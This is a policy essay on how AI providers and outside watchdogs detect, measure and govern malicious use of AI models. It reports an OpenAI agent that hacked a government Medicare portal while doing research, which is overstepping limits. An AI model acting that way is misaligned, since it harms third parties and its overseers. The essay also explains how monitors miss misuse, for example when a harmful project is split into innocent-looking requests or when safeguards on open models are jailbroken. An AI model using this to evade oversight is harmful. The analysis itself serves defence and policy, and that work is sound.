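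The better approach probably depends on what action the provider is considering. A provider can refuse a dangerous request from anyone based on its possible effects, because a refusal accuses nobody. Reporting a user to the police or naming them in public is an accusation, so it needs evidence of what that person knew. Anthropic blocked the chikungunya application because of what the research could produce, but it kept the scientists' names out of its report because identifying them could expose them to harm.

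## How much misuse do monitors miss?

An AI provider's count of banned malicious accounts leaves out the ones it never notices. A provider can miss misuse because the requests look like legitimate work, the account is under the wrong name, the provider sees only part of the operation, or it receives no requests. Even then, someone else may have useful evidence.

### Stolen keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with companies that supply their software. The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, worked for a month using only stolen API keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

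The hacktivist switched between keys that customers had accidentally exposed online. In Anthropic's logs, each request appeared under a legitimate customer's name, among that customer's own requests. Whether such an intruder stands out depends partly on how busy the account is. An extra 2,000 requests a day would quintuple the traffic of a customer who normally sends 500, but add only 2% to the traffic of one who sends 100,000.

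The content of an account's traffic may still reveal an intruder. An insurance company's account would look odd if someone began using it to probe political parties' websites. Anthropic argues that stolen business credentials are hard to detect unless someone monitors the traffic for abnormal behaviour like this.

The key's owner knows what its software is supposed to send and also receives the bill. ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, lists a case from March 2026 in which attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 of credits. A spending alert should catch theft on that scale, but it might miss a thief who uses only a few dollars' worth.

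Criminals also trade stolen keys, so outside researchers sometimes come across them. In August 2026, criminals released a batch of stolen data free on Telegram to advertise their paid subscriptions. Okta, which sells login software, searched the batch for AI keys and session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. A researcher who finds a working key can warn its owner, though other people may have copied it by then.

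### Resellers

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so the provider may have only one name on record for thousands of users. If one of a reseller's 1,000 customers is a criminal, a summary of the whole account will mostly describe the work of the other 999. Banning the account cuts off all 1,000, and the criminal can go to another reseller.

The reseller knows who paid and who sent what, but it may be a criminal enterprise too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

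Resellers hide who a user is better than they hide what the user is doing. Over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

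When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale, it can require the account holder to prove their identity. This check may identify the reseller but not the customer who sent the harmful request.

### Zero data retention

Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice from repeated flags that an attacker kept rewording a forbidden request. But if someone split a harmful project into 100 innocent-looking requests, the record would probably contain 100 unflagged results and no text to review.

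The arrangement doesn't cover all activity. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company still stores uploaded files and, for 29 days, batches of requests submitted for later processing. The 30-day storage rule closes only part of the gap because it covers only Fable and Mythos models. Apart from one case of model copying, every operation in Anthropic's September report used other models.

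The customer may have its own records. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which relies on data in the customer's storage, entered public beta in November.

### Operations split between providers

Splitting an operation between providers weakens the evidence each one has. In the earlier example, five independent signs together raised the odds of malice from 1 in 100,000 to about even. If one provider sees three of those signs and another sees the other two, the odds are only 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in 1,000 for the second. Neither would be justified in banning the account, although their combined evidence might at least justify an investigation.

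Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, split its work between AI providers while trying to copy the hacking skills of American models. It had another US company's model solve hacking exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The traffic Anthropic saw would have looked much like ordinary model testing.

Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Its employees then chose the other US company's model and the older Claude Opus 4.6 because they thought their safeguards were weaker. If misuse falls at one company, the operators may have moved to another, so a single provider's figures can't show whether misuse is falling overall. Providers can warn each other, but only about operations that at least one of them has noticed.

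### Models on private machines

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider receives the requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer also cannot ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

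The leading open-weight models are only a few months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap to the strongest closed models is probably longer, because companies may reach these scores privately before releasing a model.

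The gap in hacking skills appears to be wider. Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, October). In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held since July.

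These estimates imply that monitoring a closed model protects against misuse of its new abilities only for months. An attacker who can wait half a year can probably get similar hacking skills from an open model that nobody monitors. Defenders have about that long to use the closed model to find and repair weak points.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 already has serious cyber capabilities. In a test summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards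 barely impeded its tests of two other open-weight models.

Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, so a criminal with one computer may have to wait longer than a state agency for an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year. People who rent computing power leave payment records with the host, and perhaps other evidence. When a model runs on a private machine, the remaining evidence is of its effects, such as the victim's network records, posts on a social network or the movement of money.

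### Why copying is easier to see

Large campaigns to copy a model through distillation are much more visible. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is standard and legitimate, but Anthropic bans companies from secretly training their models on Claude's answers. The attributions and counts below are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in stopping these campaigns.

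| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

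Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, which might not look strange for a busy programmer's agent. But the operators added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. Thousands of unrelated customers would be very unlikely to use the same instruction by chance.

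A larger campaign also gives a monitor more chances to detect it. If each exchange had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would raise about 15,000 alarms. A fraudster who needed only 500 exchanges would have a 95% chance of raising none. The fraudster may also write every request differently, which would leave no pattern for a monitor to detect.

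A campaign can continue through other accounts after it is detected. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them all together rather than one at a time. An investigator could recognise Alibaba's traffic in the new accounts by its volume and repeated instruction, but a lone extortionist who changed accounts would leave much less to match.

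Copying may also worsen the blind spot around open-weight models. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. Moonshot and Zhipu, two of the companies in the table, make some of the most capable open-weight models.

### Why published cases can't give a rate

The share of misuse that a provider misses is the number of missed operations divided by the total number, caught or missed. Threat reports can't be used to calculate this share because they describe only some of the caught operations. For example, a company that catches 200 operations and describes the 20 most interesting could publish the same report whether it had missed 20 others or 20,000.

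Anthropic has good reasons to publish notable cases rather than typical ones, since another account of routine spam would teach other defenders little. The September report is therefore not evidence that most misuse involves spies, extortionists and fake newsrooms.

Publishing every detected case would not solve the problem, because some kinds of operation are easier to catch than others. Suppose a provider faces 100 noisy operations and 100 quiet ones, and catches 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Its list would contain 80 noisy operations and 10 quiet ones. Anyone studying it would think that about 89% of operations were noisy, when the true share is half.

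An absence of detected cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to help with it. Those safeguards may well be the main reason it found none, but attackers might also have preferred cheaper models, or misused the stronger ones without Anthropic noticing.

Counting bans doesn't help much either, because the number of bans can differ greatly from the number of operators affected. In Alibaba's case, thousands of bans concerned a single operator, and banning one reseller could affect many operators.

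### Testing a monitor with planted cases

A watchdog can estimate how much misuse a monitor misses by planting test cases. Testers open accounts and behave like malicious users, without causing real harm and without telling the people who run the monitor. Because the testers know how many cases they planted, they can count the misses.

Suppose they plant 50 operations and the monitor catches 35, a detection rate of 70%. If the provider caught 140 real operations in the same period, and the monitor was equally good at catching those, the total would be:

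140 / 0.70 = 200

The provider would therefore have missed about 60. With only fifty tests, however, the true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 57% to 83%, so the number missed could be between about 30 and 105.

Testers also have to behave like real offenders, and they can imitate only the behaviour they know about. If every tester opened a new account under a false name, the test would show little about how often monitors miss misuse through stolen keys. A useful test would therefore include several kinds of access, with a separate miss rate for each. It still wouldn't cover models on private machines, where the provider has no monitor to test.

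### Counting what two watchdogs both find

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. A biologist catches 60 fish from a lake, marks them and puts them back, then later catches 40 fish and finds marks on eight of them. Since 20% of the second catch has marks, the 60 marked fish are probably about 20% of all the fish in the lake, which gives a total of about 300.

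The same method can estimate the number of malicious operations. Suppose one watchdog finds 60 and another finds 40, with eight in common. If N is the total number, then:

N ≈ 60 × 40 / 8 = 300

Together they have found 92 different operations (60 + 40 − 8), so the estimate of 300 implies that both missed about 208 others. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the overlap, which is partly luck. It would be 480 with five operations in common and 200 with 12. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 300 to about 277, with a 95% range of roughly 140 to 420.

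The calculation assumes that the watchdogs work independently. In practice they often share sources. For example, the same outside investigators gave OpenAI and Anthropic evidence about the propagandist in Bangui. Sharing puts more operations on both lists, so the watchdogs seem to have found a larger share of the total than they have. Suppose the second watchdog found four of the eight operations on both lists only because the first had passed them on. Without those four, the estimate would rise from 300 to 60 × 36 / 4 = 540.

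Watchdogs can also find the same operations without sharing anything, because some operations are easy for everyone to catch. If there were 100 careless operations and 200 careful ones, one watchdog might catch half of the careless operations and 5% of the careful ones, for a total of 60. The other might catch 35% and 2.5%, for a total of 40. They would have about 18 in common, nearly all careless, and the formula would estimate a total of about 130 when the true number is 300.

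The estimate will be too high if the watchdogs fail to recognise that they have found the same operation, which may happen when they give it different names. Microsoft, for instance, called the Russian hotel Wi-Fi attacks CaptiveCrunch, while Anthropic described them as part of GTG-20006's work. If the watchdogs in the example overlooked two of their eight matches, they would estimate 400 operations instead of 300.

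Comparing two AI providers' lists of detected operations would be a poor way to estimate total misuse, because an operation that uses only one company's models can't appear on the other's list. This reduces the overlap between the lists and pushes the estimate up. Operations that run entirely on private machines appear on neither list, so the comparison provides no information about them.

A better pair of sources might be a provider and an organisation that collects reports from victims. A victim can report a scam whichever model wrote the messages. If victims were equally likely to report scams run on hosted and private models, the estimate would in principle include both. But victims often can't tell that they were dealing with an AI, and someone would have to match each victim's report to an account at the provider. Companies may not share the records needed for this matching unless they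 have a duty to report.

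## What access and powers would an outside watchdog need?

Much of what outsiders know about malicious deployment comes from reports that AI companies chose to publish, and no outsider can tell what a company left out. A watchdog with legal powers could ask its own questions. But those powers could expose the writing of many people who had done nothing wrong, so a watchdog shouldn't get more access than it needs.

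### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. OpenAI was running the agent itself and had asked it to research medical spending, so this was not a malicious deployment. The delay is still relevant to malicious deployments because it happened even though OpenAI had the agent's records and no deceptive customer to identify.

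Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
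| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Some of the delay was on the government's side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and staff then spent several days confirming the weakness.

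If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of recording the breach, its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it actually reported. But the longest delay came before OpenAI found the breach, which it did only when it went back through billions of its agents' test and training runs. No reporting deadline starts until a company has looked. A watchdog would therefore need to know how soon companies search their own logs, and it would need staff on duty to receive what they find.

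### What existing laws let outsiders see

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine the provider. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to harms such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that bans an extortionist before he breaks into any system may therefore have nothing to report. As of December 2026 the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, so there was little record of their use to judge them by.

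Some American states have passed their own incident-reporting laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for a report, but its duties were not due to begin until January 2027. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach, which hurt nobody, would probably not have qualified, and neither would most romance scams or fake newsrooms.

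Financial supervisors have much fuller access because EU investment firms report every completed trade to them, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Supervisors routinely use these records.

| Power | Who gets access | What they can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Providers' documents, the models, serious incidents | Misuse stopped before it did serious harm |
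| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers | Public posts; some internal data, if approved | Operations on smaller services |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Reports of critical safety incidents | Most fraud and propaganda |
| EU trading rules | Financial supervisors | Completed trades; orders on request | The trader's intent |

Copying the trading rules by sending a regulator every chatbot conversation would be a mistake. Trade records are short and standardised and contain little about a person's private life, whereas a conversation may include a medical history or an unpublished discovery. Supervisors would also face the same false alarms as providers do.

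### Researchers' access to platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers a right to data that is already public on these services. This right matters because companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) notes that X ended its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, a year later. The European Commission has already fined X while enforcing the DSA's rules on public data, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

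Researchers who pass a vetting process can also request non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. These data could reveal much that public pages don't show, including how a platform flags suspicious content. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. They had still approved none in mid-September, according to Bruns (2026), who reported on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants also have to guess what to ask for, because the platforms' data catalogues are superficial.

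*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data about paid political content, a subject the team had taken up after Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the system for such requests opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts. One failure was clerical: the team had submitted proof of its status in the wrong language. Others concerned data security and the amount of data requested, which are reasonable things for a regulator to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards, but they warn that an application takes lawyers, security staff and data protection officers, whose help few researchers can easily get.

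The process is also too slow for a live campaign. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited about 80 working days for an answer, whereas most of the Doppelgänger reposts that Alethea studied had disappeared from X within three days. A preservation order could avoid this problem by requiring a company to keep a copy of certain records while a regulator or judge decides whether anyone may read them. American police can already require communications companies to keep records for 90 days while they seek a court order. Preserving records is much less intrusive than letting outsiders read them, though someone still has to notice the campaign before the records disappear.

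These rules will soon apply to an AI provider. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think there is a case for treating the ordinary chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is unsettled. Even if researchers get data about chats, it will be for studying general risks, so a researcher might learn how often OpenAI's monitors flag covert propaganda without being able to find out who is behind a particular account.

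### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share information about serious incidents, set up early warnings and offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The list of signatories was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI.

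The declaration sets no deadlines. Developers agree to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate", which makes it easy to refuse. The part about incidents is weaker, since the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This part concentrates on cyber incidents, loss of control and other signs of serious harm, so it may not cover ordinary scams.

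Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Medicare case supports this criticism, because even if the Paris Call had existed in August, OpenAI could have signed it and still waited until September to contact Australia.

### Sharing evidence between providers

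The common objection that malicious users won't follow new rules matters less when the duty falls on providers. If an operation splits its work between two providers, they can compare information without the operator's cooperation.

Providers already warn each other about some cases, as Anthropic did with the network of fake dating apps. A more systematic scheme could let them check whether the same email address, phone number or payment card had appeared in a banned account elsewhere. They could compare hashes of these details instead of exchanging the details themselves. An ordinary hash wouldn't adequately protect a phone number, because a computer can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and look up the match. A separate body would have to add a secret key to the calculation and limit the number of searches.

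Deciding what to share is harder. A list of confirmed bans would miss the operation split between two providers in the earlier example, because neither provider had enough evidence to ban anyone. To catch it, providers would have to share details of accounts with only a few weak signs, and in that example 99% of the accounts with three signs would belong to innocent users.

Sharing can also spread a mistake. If five companies ban everyone on a common list, someone wrongly accused by one company loses access to all five. Each provider should treat a match as a reason to investigate and find its own evidence before banning anyone, but an overworked review team may trust the list instead. There may also be nothing to match if the operators use new identities or run a model privately.

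### Identifiers for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would help victims find out whose agent had visited them. Digital signatures are one way to build them. The operator registers with a trusted registrar and receives a secret key. Software signs each of the agent's requests with that key, and the website checks the signature against a public register. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, and the police could ask the registrar for the operator's name.

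In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have added such a signature as the agent's traffic left its network, where the agent could not omit it. Services Australia's records would then have identified OpenAI from the first day, though the agency would still have had to notice the break-in.

A criminal won't volunteer an identifier, so the scheme's value against malicious users depends on how many honest operators adopt it. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a website and ten are malicious. If half of the honest agents carry identifiers, only 1 in 500 of the unidentified ones is malicious. If 99% do, the share rises to about 1 in 11. That would justify a closer look at unidentified agents, though blocking them all would still mostly hurt honest operators.

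The calculation assumes that the website can tell agents from people. On a public site, an agent without an identifier can pretend to be a human visitor, who doesn't need one. Identifiers should work better on the control systems of a power station, where the owner knows which people and programs to expect. Identifiers also show who registered an agent but not what it is for. A thief who steals a key will look like its owner.

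### Checks on buyers

Trusted access programmes already check some users' identities. A broader rule could require checks on anyone who resells access or buys a lot of it, much as banks must check their customers.

Resellers could also assign each customer a fixed code and attach it to all of that customer's requests. The provider could then review each customer's activity separately and cut off a criminal without banning the reseller's other customers. It wouldn't need to know anyone's name unless there was a reason to ask.

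Illegal resellers would ignore such a rule, and a stolen API key would pass the check because its owner is genuine. But if legitimate resellers used customer codes, a provider could more easily spot an account that was reselling without them. The rule would also make it more expensive to open thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Alibaba's operators did. It would not affect someone running an open-weight model at home.

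Identity checks affect far more honest people than criminals. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advises platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). By the same reasoning, AI providers should verify a user's identity only where the risk justifies it.

### Audits of misuse detection

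An independent auditor could measure the error rates that providers don't publish. To estimate precision, the auditor would take a random sample of flagged accounts and decide which were malicious. A sample of about 400 would estimate precision to within roughly five percentage points, if the auditor judged the accounts correctly. The planted test accounts described earlier could help estimate how much malicious use the monitors miss. The auditor could publish both results without revealing which signals the detectors use.

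Malicious users can't opt out of an audit, but a provider might try to game it, for instance by tuning its monitors to the auditor's usual test cases. To guard against this, the auditor would have to change the tests each time and keep them secret from the monitoring team.

The DSA provides a partial model. It requires large platforms to assess their risks and undergo an outside audit every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as so long and legalistic that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search them. A few required figures, such as precision and the share of bans reversed, would be easier to compare. Platforms also pay for their own DSA audits, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, though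 there may be few firms that have the technical skill and do no business with AI companies.

### Private conversations and wrongful bans

A watchdog can investigate many cases without a copy of everyone's conversations. Chocron and colleagues' marker method, for example, requires the provider to search only a narrow window of its own logs. A judge could approve each search in advance. The provider could first report how many accounts matched, so that the judge could stop a search that matched thousands of people.

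The protection from a judge's review depends on how well the judge understands the request. A watchdog also has to trust the provider to search properly, and where zero data retention applies, there may be nothing to search. Privacy law offers some further protection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers that a large platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to formally assess the effects on privacy, although the company writes this assessment itself.

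More outside pressure could also lead to more wrongful bans. A provider that risks a fine for missing a criminal, but faces no penalty for banning an innocent customer, will tend to ban on weaker evidence. Anthropic has reversed enough bans to suggest that mistakes are already common enough to need a proper remedy. At a minimum, a banned user should get a reason, a human review and a deadline for the decision. The DSA already requires social networks to explain suspensions and lets users take disputes to an outside body, but it is less clear how far these rights protect an AI company's customers.

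An innocent person needs a detailed explanation to contest a ban, but the same details may teach an offender how to avoid detection. Some British and Canadian courts deal with secret evidence by appointing a special lawyer who can see it and argue for the accused. An appeals body could do the same for serious bans, although the lawyer usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the person who might be able to explain it.

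### Small firms

The fixed costs of compliance fall hardest on small companies. Suppose monitoring, record-keeping and audits cost every provider at least $200,000 a year. That minimum comes to two cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $200 for one with 1,000. Expensive rules could therefore strengthen the large companies that a watchdog is supposed to oversee.

An exemption for small providers would solve this problem, but malicious users could then move to exempt companies, much as Zhipu's employees moved to models that they thought had weaker safeguards. It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do, so that a small company offering a harmless writing tool has little to report, while one hosting a model with advanced hacking skills has to monitor its customers. Shared monitoring services could reduce the cost, but they would collect many companies'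 private data in one place.

### Governments and dissidents

The same powers could help a government find its critics. Exiled activists may use false names, hide their locations and coordinate in secret because they fear arrest. This can make them hard to distinguish from a covert influence operation. A government could also describe a protest as foreign propaganda and ask an AI provider who drafted the leaflets.

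Laws can restrict a watchdog to a short list of serious harms, require a court order before a provider identifies anyone, and make the watchdog publish how many requests it sends. Providers can refuse to treat political opinions as evidence. These safeguards work best where courts are independent. Elsewhere a judge may approve whatever the security services ask for, and even in a democracy a later government can add to the list of harms.

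International sharing adds a risk, because information may reach a government that the original court doesn't control. Bahrain signed the Paris Call. In 2018 a court there sentenced Nabeel Rajab, a human rights activist, to five years in prison over posts on Twitter. The declaration provides for sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" between governments but doesn't define the phrase. Before providers send anything that identifies a user, the signatories should define what they may share and forbid its use against peaceful critics. However, they could do little to enforce that ban once another government had the user's name.
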